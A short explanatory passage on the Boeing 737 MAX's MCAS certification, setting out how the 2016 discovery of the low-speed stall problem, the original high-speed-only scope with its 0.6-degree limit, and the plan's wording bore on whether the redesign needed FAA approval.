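Boeing discovered the low-speed stall problem only when the MAX began flying in 2016. A plan written honestly in 2014 would therefore have covered MCAS only at high speed, with a limit of 0.6 degrees. The redesign would have fallen outside that plan on both counts, so Boeing would have needed the FAA's approval before going ahead. But if the FAA had accepted a vaguer plan that let Boeing adjust MCAS as flight tests required, Boeing could have made the redesign without further approval.
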